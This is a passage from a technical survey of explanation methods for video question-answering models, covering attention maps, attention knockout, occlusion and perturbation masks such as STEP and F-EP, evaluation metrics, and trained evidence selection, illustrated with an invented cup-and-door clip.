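By contrast, blocking the connection to the wall raises the score to 3.25. The softmax redistributes the wall's weight among the remaining tokens, so the door's weight rises to 0.75 and the cup's to 0.25. The wall has almost no content, but its large weight was keeping the other tokens' contributions small.

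Some vision encoders produce a few tokens with unusually long vectors, which often lie on plain background and appear as bright spots in attention maps. Zhang and colleagues replaced about 13 such tokens per example with an average visual token, and the accuracy of two LLaVA-NeXT models on open-ended questions fell by only 2.0 and 3.4 points. They selected the tokens by vector length, not attention weight, so the result is only indirect evidence that real models have tokens that receive high attention but matter little to the answer.

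### Selecting frames to check a statement

*Explainable Video Entailment with Grounded Visual Evidence* (Chen and Kong, 2021) builds frame selection into the model. Its task, video entailment, is to judge whether a clip and its subtitles support a written statement, which is similar to yes-or-no VideoQA. The model selects frames by a learned matching score instead of attention weights, but readers can likewise inspect the selected frames.

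A parser first extracts the phrase "the woman wearing jeans" from a statement about her children's pony lessons. A detector then finds the people in one frame for each line of dialogue, and a small network scores how well each person matches the phrase. The training data has no labels showing where or when the person appears, so the network learns to score phrases from true statements about a clip higher than phrases from other clips. It also learns from false versions of the same statements, such as one that describes a man's red cape as blue.

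If nobody in the clip matches the phrase, the model rejects the statement. Otherwise, it marks the frames where the person appears, along with the dialogue at those moments. A second network then judges the statement using the marked frames and dialogue as well as the full video and subtitles.

Chen and Kong tested the model on VIOLIN, a dataset of 95,322 statements about 15,887 video clips, in which half the statements are true. Their model was slightly more accurate than the one published with the dataset, scoring 68.15% against 67.23% with visual features that capture motion, and 68.39% against 67.60% with features from single images. The version using single-image features still accepted about 43% of the false statements. Without the marked frames and dialogue, its accuracy fell back to 67.60%.

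When the model rejects a statement because nobody matches the phrase, that explanation is faithful by design, since the missing match decides the answer. The marked frames are weaker evidence, because the second network also receives the whole clip and may ignore the marks when judging any particular statement.

The model also draws a heatmap over the words of a rejected statement to show which ones are false. Chen and Kong report an explanation accuracy of 75.20%, which they define as the percentage of a statement's words that the model explains correctly. This figure doesn't show how many of the false words the heatmap found. Statements in VIOLIN have 18 words on average, and if two of 18 words were false, a heatmap that marked nothing would be right about the other 16, or 89%.

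### Comparing attention with moments that people marked

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether VideoQA models attend to the part of the clip that contains the answer. It introduced NExT-GQA, which adds time labels to the validation and test questions of NExT-QA. Annotators marked 10,531 segments for 8,911 questions. In the test set, the average segment lasts 6.7 seconds and the average video 39.5 seconds. The training questions have no time labels, so a model has to learn to find the relevant segment from questions and answers alone.

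The researchers derive a time span from attention by finding the frame with the highest weight and extending the span around it for as long as the weights stay above a threshold. For FrozenBiLM, which processes video and text together, they use the weights of the token that predicts the answer, averaged over heads. For Temp[CLIP], which encodes them separately, they use the attention that summarises the frames. They choose the threshold that gives the best results.

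A model's span counts as correct if at least half of it lies inside the segment that annotators marked. The fraction of the span that lies inside is called intersection over prediction (IoP). If annotators marked seconds 10–17 and the model's span covers seconds 12–14, the IoP is 100%, although the span covers only two of the seven marked seconds. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because one short moment can be enough to answer a question. Grounded accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives both a correct answer and a correct span.

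Xiao and colleagues also built a version in which the selected moment influences the answer. A small network predicts the centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ of a bell curve over the clip. The model weights the frames by this curve before answering, and the selected span runs from $\mu-\gamma\sigma$ to $\mu+\gamma\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the span in a 40-second clip covers seconds 16–24. In an additional training task, the model picks the right question for the selected moment from a list. Without this task, the network learns only from whether the answer is right. The results below are for the version trained with this task, whose reported spans combine the bell curve with attention.

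| Model and source of the span | Correct answer | Correct span | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp[CLIP], attention | 59.4% | 25.5% | 15.2% |
| Temp[CLIP], bell curve | 60.2% | 25.5% | 16.0% |
| FrozenBiLM, attention | 69.1% | 22.1% | 15.8% |
| FrozenBiLM, bell curve | 70.8% | 23.7% | 17.5% |
| People (10% of the test set) | 93.3% | 86.2% | 82.1% |

The scores for attention are close to chance. The marked segment takes up about 21% of the video on average, so a very short span placed at random would fall inside it about 21% of the time. FrozenBiLM's attention scores 22.1%, which is barely better. The models look fairly good against the benchmark's random baseline because that baseline selects the whole video and gets only 8.7% of spans right.

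A correct span also made a correct answer hardly any more likely. If correct answers and correct spans were independent, FrozenBiLM would get both right on 69.1% × 22.1% = 15.3% of questions, and the actual figure is 15.8%. For Temp[CLIP], the calculation gives 15.1%, and the actual figure is 15.2%.

The models may have answered without the marked moments, or attention may be a poor guide to what they used. Xiao and colleagues favour the first explanation and have separate evidence for it. FrozenBiLM's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.2% when they gave it only frames from outside the marked segment, and to 68.5% when they gave it only frames from inside. If a model doesn't need the marked moment, a map that highlights other frames could be faithful even though it looks wrong to a person. Frames outside the segment may also show the result of the event, like the open door in frames 7–8 of the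 invented clip.

Other tests by Xiao and colleagues, on the original NExT-QA questions, also suggest that the models needed little of the video. A text-only model scored 49.3%, a model given only the middle frame scored 60.6%, and Temp[CLIP], the best model in that comparison, scored 63.2% with 32 frames. Using 32 frames instead of one added only 2.6 points. The text-only score is higher than the 40.3% that Piercy and colleagues measured for a Gemini model, probably because Xiao and colleagues' model was trained on the dataset's questions and answers.

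The bell curve improved grounded accuracy by at most 1.7 points over attention. It only reduces the weight of frames outside the selected moment, so they can still affect the answer. A single bell curve also fits poorly when the evidence is in separate moments, as it is for about 10% of the questions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study text models had already disagreed about whether attention explains an output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and often found only weak agreement. They then searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged, and often found some. They argued that if a network gives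 the same answer with very different weights, nobody should treat the original weights as the reason for that answer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example, whereas a real network computes its weights with the same parameters every time. When they trained whole networks to reproduce the original outputs with different attention, it was harder to make the weights diverge from the originals. They also used the weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately, and the original weights helped it more than the artificial ones. On some datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered accuracy only slightly, so the learned weights contributed little there. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

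The cup-and-door clip illustrates this last point. Frames 5–6 and frames 7–8 are each sufficient for the answer, so a map of either pair would show enough evidence, and neither map rules out the other. But a reader who wants to know which pair the model used in this case still has a reason to side with Jain and Wallace, because the weights alone may not show which it was.

The networks in this dispute were also much simpler than a video language model, which passes information through dozens of attention layers. An experimenter can test such a model more directly by blocking some of its attention connections and checking whether the answer changes.

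### Cutting connections

This technique, attention knockout, is a perturbation of the model's internal connections. Geva and colleagues introduced it for text models in 2023. The experimenter sets the mask $M$ to $-\infty$ for chosen pairs of tokens in chosen layers, runs the model again and compares the answer's probability with its original value:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}\times 100\%$$

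A fall from 0.90 to 0.72, for example, is a change of −20%.

Kim and colleagues applied this to an image model that they had trained further on video. The model has 32 layers and receives eight frames of 144 tokens each. They tested it on five types of question from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are hard to answer from a single scene, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. In most tests, they blocked connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking them in a single layer had little effect, because each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector, so the old content passes through, and neighbouring layers can make the same connection.

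When the researchers blocked all attention between frames in one half of the layers, accuracy fell by these percentages:

| Question | First half blocked | Second half blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions occurs | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Which action comes first | 20.2 | 0.7 |
| Which scene follows which | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Which way an object moves | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| How many objects are moving | 60.8 | 1.2 |

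Blocking the first half changed the model's open-ended answer for one clip from standing up to sitting down on a chair. The same blocking mostly had little effect on the original image model, which suggests that training on video created the dependence on attention between frames.

Kim and colleagues then traced how information moves from the video to the answer. It passes from the video to the question and answer options in the early and middle layers, and from there to the last token in the middle and later layers. The last token gets most of its information from the words of the correct option and little directly from the video. The probability of that option rises sharply from about layer 20. A heatmap computed from the last token could therefore miss most of the visual evidence, because the model has already copied it into the text tokens.

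Open-ended questions have no answer options to carry the visual information, so the last token collects it directly. As the answer gets longer, the model draws more on the verbs it has already written and less on the question and the video. An attention map for a late word may therefore show little attention to the video, even if the video determined the earlier words.

To check whether these routes are enough, the researchers blocked every connection except those they had identified. As a control, they blocked the same number of connections at random.

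| Model | Connections kept | TVBench, all connections | Chosen connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, trained on video | 42% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, trained on video | 40% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 22.2% |

The chosen connections are therefore sufficient, or nearly so. The researchers chose the layers using one type of TVBench question, so the TVBench results are not fully independent. However, accuracy also held up on TOMATO, a separate benchmark, where the LLaVA model's accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.2%.

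### Do the frames need to exchange information?

In *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about attention between frames. They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 32 frames per video. In separate runs, they blocked attention from text to video, between frames and within each frame.

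Blocking text-to-video attention in every layer reduced the models' accuracy to between 48% and 70% of normal. Blocking it only in the last 40% of the layers had little or no effect, so the necessary video information had apparently already reached the text by then. This fits the route that Kim and colleagues found. But when Gou and colleagues blocked all attention between frames in every layer, accuracy fell only slightly.

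The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. TVBench focuses on order and motion, while the benchmarks in the second study cover a wider range of questions. Song and colleagues found that models often keep most of their accuracy on VideoQA benchmarks when the frames are in random order. A question that doesn't depend on order may not require the frames to exchange information. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that on Video-MME, one of the benchmarks Gou and colleagues used, blocking attention between frames clearly hurt their model on questions about actions but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial layout.

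The studies also used different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues tested only questions the model had answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall, while Gou and colleagues used all the questions, where new correct answers can offset new mistakes. In the models Gou and colleagues tested, text tokens could still draw on every frame, which gave the models another way to compare frames. Running both procedures on the same models and questions would show how much each difference matters.

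Gou and colleagues used their results to reduce computation. They removed the video tokens after layer 18 and allowed attention only within frames in the first eight layers. In LLaVA-Video, this cut the computation for attention to 37.1% of its normal level. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 60.0% on Video-MME and from 61.1% to 60.8% on MVBench, a benchmark of short clips. When they only removed the video tokens after layer 18, 64.3% of the computation remained, and none of the three benchmark scores fell by more than 0.4 points.

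### Blocking the tokens of one object

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on the object that a question is about. They used questions from STAR, a benchmark of everyday actions, and first replaced the content of the object's tokens with an average visual token. In a LLaVA-NeXT model trained on video, replacing 354 object tokens on average lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 100% to 17.3%. Replacing 900 random tokens lowered it only to 89.3%.

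This contrast is partly a result of the choice of questions, which included only those that the model answered correctly with the object visible and incorrectly with it masked. The experiment shows that the object's information is largely in the tokens at its location, but it does not measure how often VideoQA models depend on a single object.

The researchers then left the tokens intact and blocked only their direct connections to the last token. In the same model, blocking these connections in all layers lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 83 points when they replaced the tokens' content. Much of the object's information must therefore reach the answer indirectly, which agrees with the route through the question and options that Kim and colleagues identified.

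Blocking every connection to the last token except those from the object reduced accuracy by 97 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs the wider context before it can use the object. But this mask covers many more tokens than the object mask. If the description is literal, it also cuts the last token off from the question, which would make almost any model fail. A fairer control would block the same number of visual tokens elsewhere in the clip.

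They also tried strengthening connections by picking out heads that attend to several frames spread over the clip and multiplying their outputs by a constant. On TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time, doing this in layers 20–25 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL with 16 frames from 73.6% to 76.0%. The same change lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 62.8% in a LLaVA-OneVision model trained on images. The 2.4-point gain was the largest in a search over several groups of layers, models and frame counts, so it is only modest evidence that these heads do the reasoning about time.

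### What blocking cannot show

A small loss after blocking doesn't prove the model wasn't using the connection. The information may take another route, as it does when an experimenter blocks only one layer. Two routes may also carry the same information, just as frames 5–6 and 7–8 can stand in for each other in the cup-and-door clip. Blocking either one alone would then change little, even if the model normally uses both.

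A large loss is also ambiguous, because blocking puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. The softmax redistributes the missing weight, as in the blank wall example, and later layers receive unfamiliar vectors. With random blocking, VideoLLaMA3 scored 22.2% on TVBench, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was probably no longer answering normally, so this score is weak evidence about the value of any particular connection. Replacing the content of tokens can cause the same problem. In a 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing just 100 random visual tokens lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 46 points.

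Blocking attention can also make the question easier. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the wrong option, the probability of the right answer rose. They suggest that the model had one fewer option to consider. Such a rise doesn't mean that the wrong option's tokens carried misleading evidence from the video.

Even a clear result shows only where information travels, not what it means. Suppose blocking the connections from frames 5–6 to the question makes the cup-and-door model fail. The model might have used those frames to work out that the door opened after the cup went down, or it might only have recognised someone opening a door. Performance could drop by the same amount in both cases. Asking instead what she does before opening the door would help distinguish them.

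The logit lens is an attempt to read the content of a token's vector. It passes the vector from an intermediate layer through the model's final output layer and lists the words that become most likely. Kim and colleagues counted how often this produced 19 words for people, things and places, such as "cup", and 13 words for actions and changes, such as "put". The first group appeared in the very early layers and the second from the middle layers onwards. But the second group also contains "open", which could describe either a woman opening a door or a door that is already open. Only the woman opening the door is an event, so the two are different evidence for a question about what happened after the cup was put down.

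Information can also be present in a vector without affecting the answer. In their work on SPOD, Lin and colleagues found that frames at scene changes had distinctive vectors in the middle layers. They argue that video language models contain more information about time than they use. Reading a word such as "open" from a visual token therefore doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

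## Masking parts of the video

Masking changes the clip and leaves the model as it is, unlike attention knockout, which blocks connections inside the model. If hiding the door makes a model less confident that the woman opens it, the answer probably depended on something in the hidden region. Most masking methods for video come from work on classifiers that name an action or an object. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the probability of the chosen class for a clip $x$, which in VideoQA would be the probability of an answer.

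### Covering one block at a time

Occlusion analysis, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for images in 2014, covers one patch, records how far the score falls, moves the patch and repeats. In a video, the patch becomes a block with a height, a width and a duration. The importance of a block $B$ is

$$S(B)=f(x)-f(x_{-B})$$

where $x_{-B}$ is the clip with that block covered.

Block size limits how much detail the map can show. When Uchiyama and colleagues compared this method with their own, each block lasted half the frames and covered 2% of the picture. Masking any block that overlaps a very short event lowers the score, so with blocks this long the heat could spread over most of the clip.

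Short blocks have a different problem, which is that repeated evidence hides itself. For the cup-and-door clip, with blocks that cover whole frames, the results are:

| Frames hidden | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 |
| 5–6 | 0.06 |
| 7–8 | 0.02 |
| 3–6 | 0.06 |
| 5–8 | 0.50 |

Two-frame blocks would therefore give an almost blank map. The two separate falls add up to 0.08, so 0.42 of the total loss appears only when both pairs are missing. Masking a four-frame block reveals this loss if the block covers frames 5–8 but not if it covers frames 3–6.

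Hiding blocks in pairs would help when the evidence appears twice, but 196 blocks form 19,110 pairs, and the evidence may appear three times. Shapley values account for repeated evidence by averaging each block's effect over many combinations of the other blocks.

### Masks that follow the movement

A fixed block covers a moving person in some frames and the background in others, so the adaptive method of Uchiyama and colleagues moves the mask with the content. It places a grid of points on the first frame (196 points for a frame of 112 by 112 pixels) and puts a small square mask around each. It then moves each mask through the clip using optical flow, an estimate of where each point in one frame moves in the next. If a point leaves the frame, its mask ends.

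One square rarely covers a whole person, so the method joins each mask to the three others whose movements are most similar. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two masks' movement vectors, which list every step from frame to frame. This measure ignores position, so the method could also join masks on two people who walk the same way.

If $\Omega_i$ is 0 where joined mask $i$ covers the clip and 1 elsewhere, the final map is

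$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\Omega_i\odot x)\,\Omega_i$$

A region ends up bright if the score stays high when the region is visible and falls when a mask hides it.

On R(2+1)D, a 3D action classifier, the hottest point in the adaptive method's maps fell in or near the human-drawn box around the person 74.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for plain occlusion. The adaptive method was also faster on a similar network, taking 0.73 seconds per map compared with 4.76 for plain occlusion.

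Masks that follow an object have an advantage that this test doesn't measure. A mask on the door would normally hide it in every frame, removing both the door opening and the door standing open, so the loss would be visible. But each mask has a single weight for its whole path, so the map can't show which moment mattered. An object that enters after the first frame may also have no mask of its own.

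### What to put in the hole

A black rectangle has sharp edges and a flat colour that probably never appeared in the model's training data. The score may therefore fall because the clip looks strange, even if the hidden region contained no evidence. This out-of-distribution objection applies to every method that masks the input of an already trained model. A size-matched control, which is a second mask of the same area and duration placed elsewhere, partly addresses the problem. If both masks lower the score equally, the fall from the first mask is weak evidence that the region it hid mattered.

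Uchiyama and colleagues also tried a less artificial fill. They estimated the mean and variance of the patches around the hole, drew random replacements from a normal distribution with those values, and averaged the resulting scores. They tested it on a faster version of their method, which estimates each change in score from the gradient. The new fill raised the share of hottest points in or near the box from 54.7% to 76.3% on one network and from 60.7% to 78.9% on another. The choice of fill can therefore affect what a map highlights as much as the choice of method does.

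Filling a masked region from its surroundings may leave some of the evidence in place, because a hole in the middle of a door is filled with door-coloured pixels. Blurring also leaves evidence behind, since a blurred door still has the shape of a door.

### Searching for the best mask

Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP), the method that Li and colleagues introduced in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, reverses the test. Instead of hiding one region at a time, it looks for a small region that preserves the score when everything else is blurred. The result is a mask $M$ with a value between 0 (blurred) and 1 (kept) for every pixel of every frame:

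$$M\otimes x = M\odot x+(1-M)\odot \operatorname{blur}(x)$$

An earlier approach for images minimised the area of the mask and maximised the score at the same time, but the two aims were hard to balance. STEP fixes the share $v$ of the video to keep and searches for the best mask of that size. In the notation of the 2021 follow-up, where Li and colleagues give the full objective, it is

$$M_v=\arg\min_M\left\{\lambda_1 L_S^{v}(M)+\lambda_2 L_S^{\beta v}(M*K)-f(M\otimes x)\right\}$$

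with

$$L_S^{v}(M)=\left\lVert\operatorname{sort}(M)-r_v\right\rVert^2$$

The last term in the objective rewards a high score for the masked clip. The first term controls the mask's area. It sorts the mask's values from highest to lowest and compares them with a template $r_v$, in which a share $v$ of the values are 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose a mask has four values, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, and $v$ is one half. The sorted values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the template is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.15. The penalty is zero when exactly half of the values are 1 and the rest are 0, regardless of their positions in the mask.

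The middle term encourages smoothness over space and time. It averages the mask within a small ellipsoid $K$ that extends over several frames, and applies the same penalty to the averages. The constant $\beta$ adjusts the target because averaging changes the number of values. For example, in one dimension with eight frames, a mask that keeps frames 5 and 6 has an average of 1 over those two frames. A mask that keeps frames 2 and 5 averages at most 0.5 over any two neighbouring frames, so its penalty is larger.

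The search improves the mask in small gradient steps. As Li and colleagues say, the method can be used without knowledge of the network's internal structure, but computing the gradients requires access to the network's weights. STEP is also slow, at 18.7 seconds per map in the comparison by Uchiyama and colleagues. The follow-up produces a heatmap by adding up the masks for areas of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and blurring the sum.

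A second step can search for the smallest area that keeps the score above a chosen level. Li and colleagues used this to compare two kinds of action classifier on UCF101-24, a dataset of 24 actions. R(2+1)D needed 17.0% of the video to keep its original score, while a recurrent network that encodes each frame separately needed 28.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network gets almost no information from a frame if the mask keeps too little of it.

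### Why the mask needs smoothing, and what smoothing adds

Without a smoothness term, the search can find scattered pixels that happen to trigger a high score, as in an adversarial attack on an image classifier. In the original STEP experiments, unsmoothed masks also tended to keep too much of the first and last frames for R(2+1)D and of the early frames for the recurrent network.

Li and colleagues tested how accurately the masks located actions in time by joining 100 kitchen actions to neighbouring footage without the action. On R(2+1)D, the most important frame fell inside the action in 34% of cases without smoothing, 46% with a simple blur over time and 47% with STEP. On the recurrent network, the figures were 31%, 47% and 49%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from smoothing in general, not from the ellipsoid. Excitation backpropagation, which they tried only on the recurrent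 network, did better than any of these masks, at 57%.

The follow-up used larger test sets and added Something-Something-V2. In the third dataset, EPIC-Object, a classifier must name an object in a first-person kitchen video. The table gives insertion scores, where higher is better.

| Network and dataset | Grad-CAM | STEP without smoothness over time | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D, UCF101-24 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
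| R(2+1)D, EPIC-Object | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| R(2+1)D, Something-Something-V2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Recurrent, UCF101-24 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent, EPIC-Object | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Recurrent, Something-Something-V2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Smoothing helped on the 3D network and made little difference on the recurrent one. STEP also came closest to the human-drawn boxes in all four comparisons on the two datasets that have them. On UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, it placed its hottest point in or near the box 56.1% of the time. Some of its misses could still reflect what the network relied on, since the masks for basketball sometimes kept the backboard instead of the player.

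The smoothness term shapes the explanation as well as protecting it. The best-performing ellipsoid was eight frames long, half of the network's 16-frame input. STEP therefore favours compact regions that span several frames, whether or not the model used evidence of that shape. For example, a question about whether a door has changed since the start of a clip may depend on one frame at each end, but a smooth mask would tend to spread around one of them or include frames the model didn't need.

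Fixing the mask's area adds another arbitrary choice. If the mask for the cup-and-door clip can keep two whole frames, the best of the pairs in the table is frames 5–6, with a probability of 0.88. The mask then leaves out frames 7–8, although they reach 0.84 on their own. If it can keep four frames, frames 5–8 give 0.90, but frames 5–6 plus two frames of the woman holding the cup give 0.88, so a small error in the search could easily put the cup in the explanation.

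### Filtering the search by frequency

F-EP, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, keeps the fixed area but replaces STEP's smoothness penalty. At each step of the search, it applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves over height, width and time. Slow waves describe large shapes and gradual changes, and fast waves describe edges, texture and noise. The method keeps a chosen share of the slowest waves and sometimes of the fastest, discards those in between, and converts the result back into an update for the mask:

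$$M_{\text{new}}=M+\varepsilon\,\widetilde{\nabla M}$$

Here $\widetilde{\nabla M}$ is the filtered gradient and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. STEP penalises scattered masks after the search produces them, while F-EP removes much of the scatter from each update.

Lin and colleagues tested R(2+1)D and TSM on UCF101-24, and R(2+1)D alone on EPIC-Object. In the table, accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the marked regions alone, and overlap is how well those regions match human-drawn boxes.

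| Method | R(2+1)D, UCF101-24: accuracy / overlap | TSM, UCF101-24: accuracy / overlap | R(2+1)D, EPIC-Object: accuracy / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.1% / 28.9% | 11.2% / 0.1% | 48.0% / 27.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 58.3% / 35.1% | 74.8% / 17.4% | 42.1% / 30.6% |
| STEP | 67.1% / 63.8% | 65.2% / 73.9% | 43.8% / 61.0% |
| F-EP | 73.4% / 67.0% | 71.0% / 74.6% | 44.4% / 67.8% |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently. STEP and F-EP have an advantage in the accuracy test because both search directly for a region that keeps the score high, but both do worse than Grad-CAM++ on TSM and than Grad-CAM on EPIC-Object. The overlap figures measure plausibility, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that more plausible masks can be less faithful. In one of their examples, the unsmoothed mask preserved a probability of 1.0 and the clearer F-EP mask only 0.85.

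A more basic problem in the kitchen videos is that F-EP marks a region in every frame, even though the named object is absent from some. In a clip labelled "cupboard", it marked a closet. Viewers could mistake a region marked in every frame for evidence that the model tracked an object throughout the clip.

### Two measures that disagree

Researchers often compare heatmaps by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the clip in order of importance, so a good map should make the score fall quickly and give a low average. Insertion starts from an empty clip and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a high average. The results of Uchiyama and colleagues for R(2+1)D on the full UCF101 dataset show how differently the two can rank the same maps:

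| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.056 | 0.275 | 0.219 |
| STEP | 0.150 | 0.607 | 0.457 |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.182 | 0.688 | 0.507 |
| Plain occlusion | 0.225 | 0.644 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.245 | 0.674 | 0.429 |

SmoothGrad is best on deletion and worst on insertion. Removing the scattered dots it marks damages the whole clip. Adaptive occlusion scores better here on the difference between the two measures, but SmoothGrad scores better on TimeSformer, a video transformer (0.075 against 0.069).

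In the STEP follow-up, Li and colleagues tried to find out which measure to trust. They assumed that a reasonable method should beat a random map, and that methods should rank in roughly the same order from one clip to the next. From these assumptions they built a reliability score:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{p<q}w_pw_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q}w_pw_q}$$

Here $\rho_{pq}$ is the rank correlation between the methods' results on clips $p$ and $q$, and $w_p$ is the share of methods that beat the random map on clip $p$. Deletion was much less reliable than insertion. On average, removing pixels at random lowered the score faster than removing those Grad-CAM marked. In one example with 20% of the pixels removed, the randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise but got the lower score. The researchers concluded that small scattered holes can mislead a network as an adversarial attack does,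 and stopped using deletion.

Their evidence against deletion is strong, but it doesn't show that insertion is accurate. A measure that always gives higher scores to smooth maps would rank methods consistently and so look reliable. Insertion also doesn't account for repeated evidence, as two possible rankings of the cup-and-door frames show. The averages below come from restoring or removing two frames at a time.

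| Frames, most important first | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6, 7–8, 1–2, 3–4 | 0.895 | 0.51 |
| 5–6, 1–2, 3–4, 7–8 | 0.885 | 0.73 |

The second ranking puts the open door last, although it is the only other evidence for the answer. This mistake barely affects the insertion score, because frames 5–6 have already raised the probability to 0.88, but it clearly worsens the deletion score, because the open door keeps the probability at 0.84 until the final step.

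VideoQA insertion scores also need correcting for the probability the model assigns to the right answer without the video. These classifiers did not need this correction because the follow-up starts insertion from an average training image, for which the probability of the correct class is close to zero. The cup-and-door model starts at 0.40 with no video, so even a ranking that puts all the door frames last (1–2, 3–4, 7–8, 5–6) gets an insertion score of 0.635. Subtracting 0.40 and dividing by the 0.50 that the clip adds reduces this to 0.47, compared with 0.99 for the best ranking.

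Retraining a network on masked clips avoids the objection that these clips look unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues kept only the pixels that each map ranked highest, trained a new R(2+1)D on the masked clips and measured its accuracy. With 5% or 10% of the pixels kept, STEP's maps gave clearly higher accuracy than the other maps. But this test shows which pixels a new network can learn from, and the original network may have used different ones. The new network might also learn to recognise an action from the outline of the mask.

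### Blacking out, freezing and shuffling

All the masks described so far remove part of the picture. Experimenters can also keep the picture and remove the movement or the order of events, to test whether the model relies on them.

| Change | What the model still receives | What a fall in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Black out some frames | The other frames | The model needed something in the missing frames, or the black frames disturbed it |
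| Freeze a stretch by repeating one frame | The scene's appearance | The model needed the movement or a detail in another frame |
| Shuffle the frames | Every frame, in the wrong order | The model needed the order, or the sudden jumps disturbed it |

The result of freezing depends on which frame the experimenter repeats. Replacing frames 5–6 of the cup-and-door clip with copies of frame 4 removes the moment when the door opens. Replacing them with copies of frame 7 shows the open door for longer, so the model might well still answer correctly. If performance fell only in the first case, that would suggest that the model relies more on the door's state than on the woman's movement.

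Shuffling frames can show whether a model uses the order of events. If the experimenter moves the cup frames to the end, the woman opens the door before she puts the cup down, and "she opens the door" is no longer the right answer. A model that uses the word "after" should give that answer a lower probability. If the probability stays at 0.90, the model probably doesn't use the order. Hiding the cup frames couldn't show this directly, because a model's answer might stay the same when the cup is missing but change when the cup appears at the wrong time.

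The model's input format complicates these tests. If Molmo2's written timestamps move with the shuffled frames, the model could in principle use them to recover the original order, but if they stay in place, they indicate the wrong order. In a model that encodes frames in pairs, shuffling single frames also creates pairs that weren't in the original video, and blacking out one frame changes the tokens for both frames in its pair.

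### Training a model to select its evidence

A different approach builds the mask into the VideoQA model and trains the two together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering*, were concerned with shortcuts such as a running track. Most training videos with a track had the answer "race", so a model could answer "race" even when the man in the clip was jumping. Their method, IGV, divides the video into segments and selects a causal scene, the segments that should determine the answer. If $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question, $C$ the causal scene and $T$ the rest of the video, the assumption behind the method is

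$$A \perp T \mid C,Q$$

Once the question and the causal scene are known, the rest of the video should make no difference to the answer. Li later restated this condition in the work on causal scenes described earlier.

A small network compares each segment with the question and makes a yes-or-no selection, using a technique that still allows gradients to pass through the choice. There are no labels for the right segments, so training relies on three versions of each video: the selected segments $c$, the remaining segments $t$, and a video that combines $c$ with segments $t^*$ from other training videos. With $g$ for the model's probabilities over all answers, $a$ for the correct answer and $u$ for equal probabilities, the training loss is

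$$\mathcal{L}=\operatorname{XE}(g(c,q),a)+\eta_1\operatorname{KL}(g(t,q),u)+\eta_2\,\mathbb{E}_{t^*}\operatorname{KL}\big(g(c\cup t^*,q),g(c,q)\big)$$

XE is the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are constants. The first term trains the model to answer correctly from the selected segments alone, which is sufficiency. The second trains it to have no preference among answers when it sees only the rest, which encourages necessity and also discourages guessing from the question. The third trains it to give the same answer whatever surrounds the selected segments. If the man jumps on a track, the answer should still be "jump" when the other segments show clouds or the sea.

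Training on these mixed videos largely avoids the out-of-distribution objection, because the model becomes used to them, but repeated evidence is still a problem. Suppose IGV selects frames 5–6 of the cup-and-door clip. The remaining frames include 7–8, which show the open door, and the second term penalises the model for answering from these remaining frames. Training could lead IGV to add frames 7–8 to the causal scene, which would improve the explanation. It could also teach the model to ignore open doors, and the selection would then look complete only because the model had lost a valid source of evidence.

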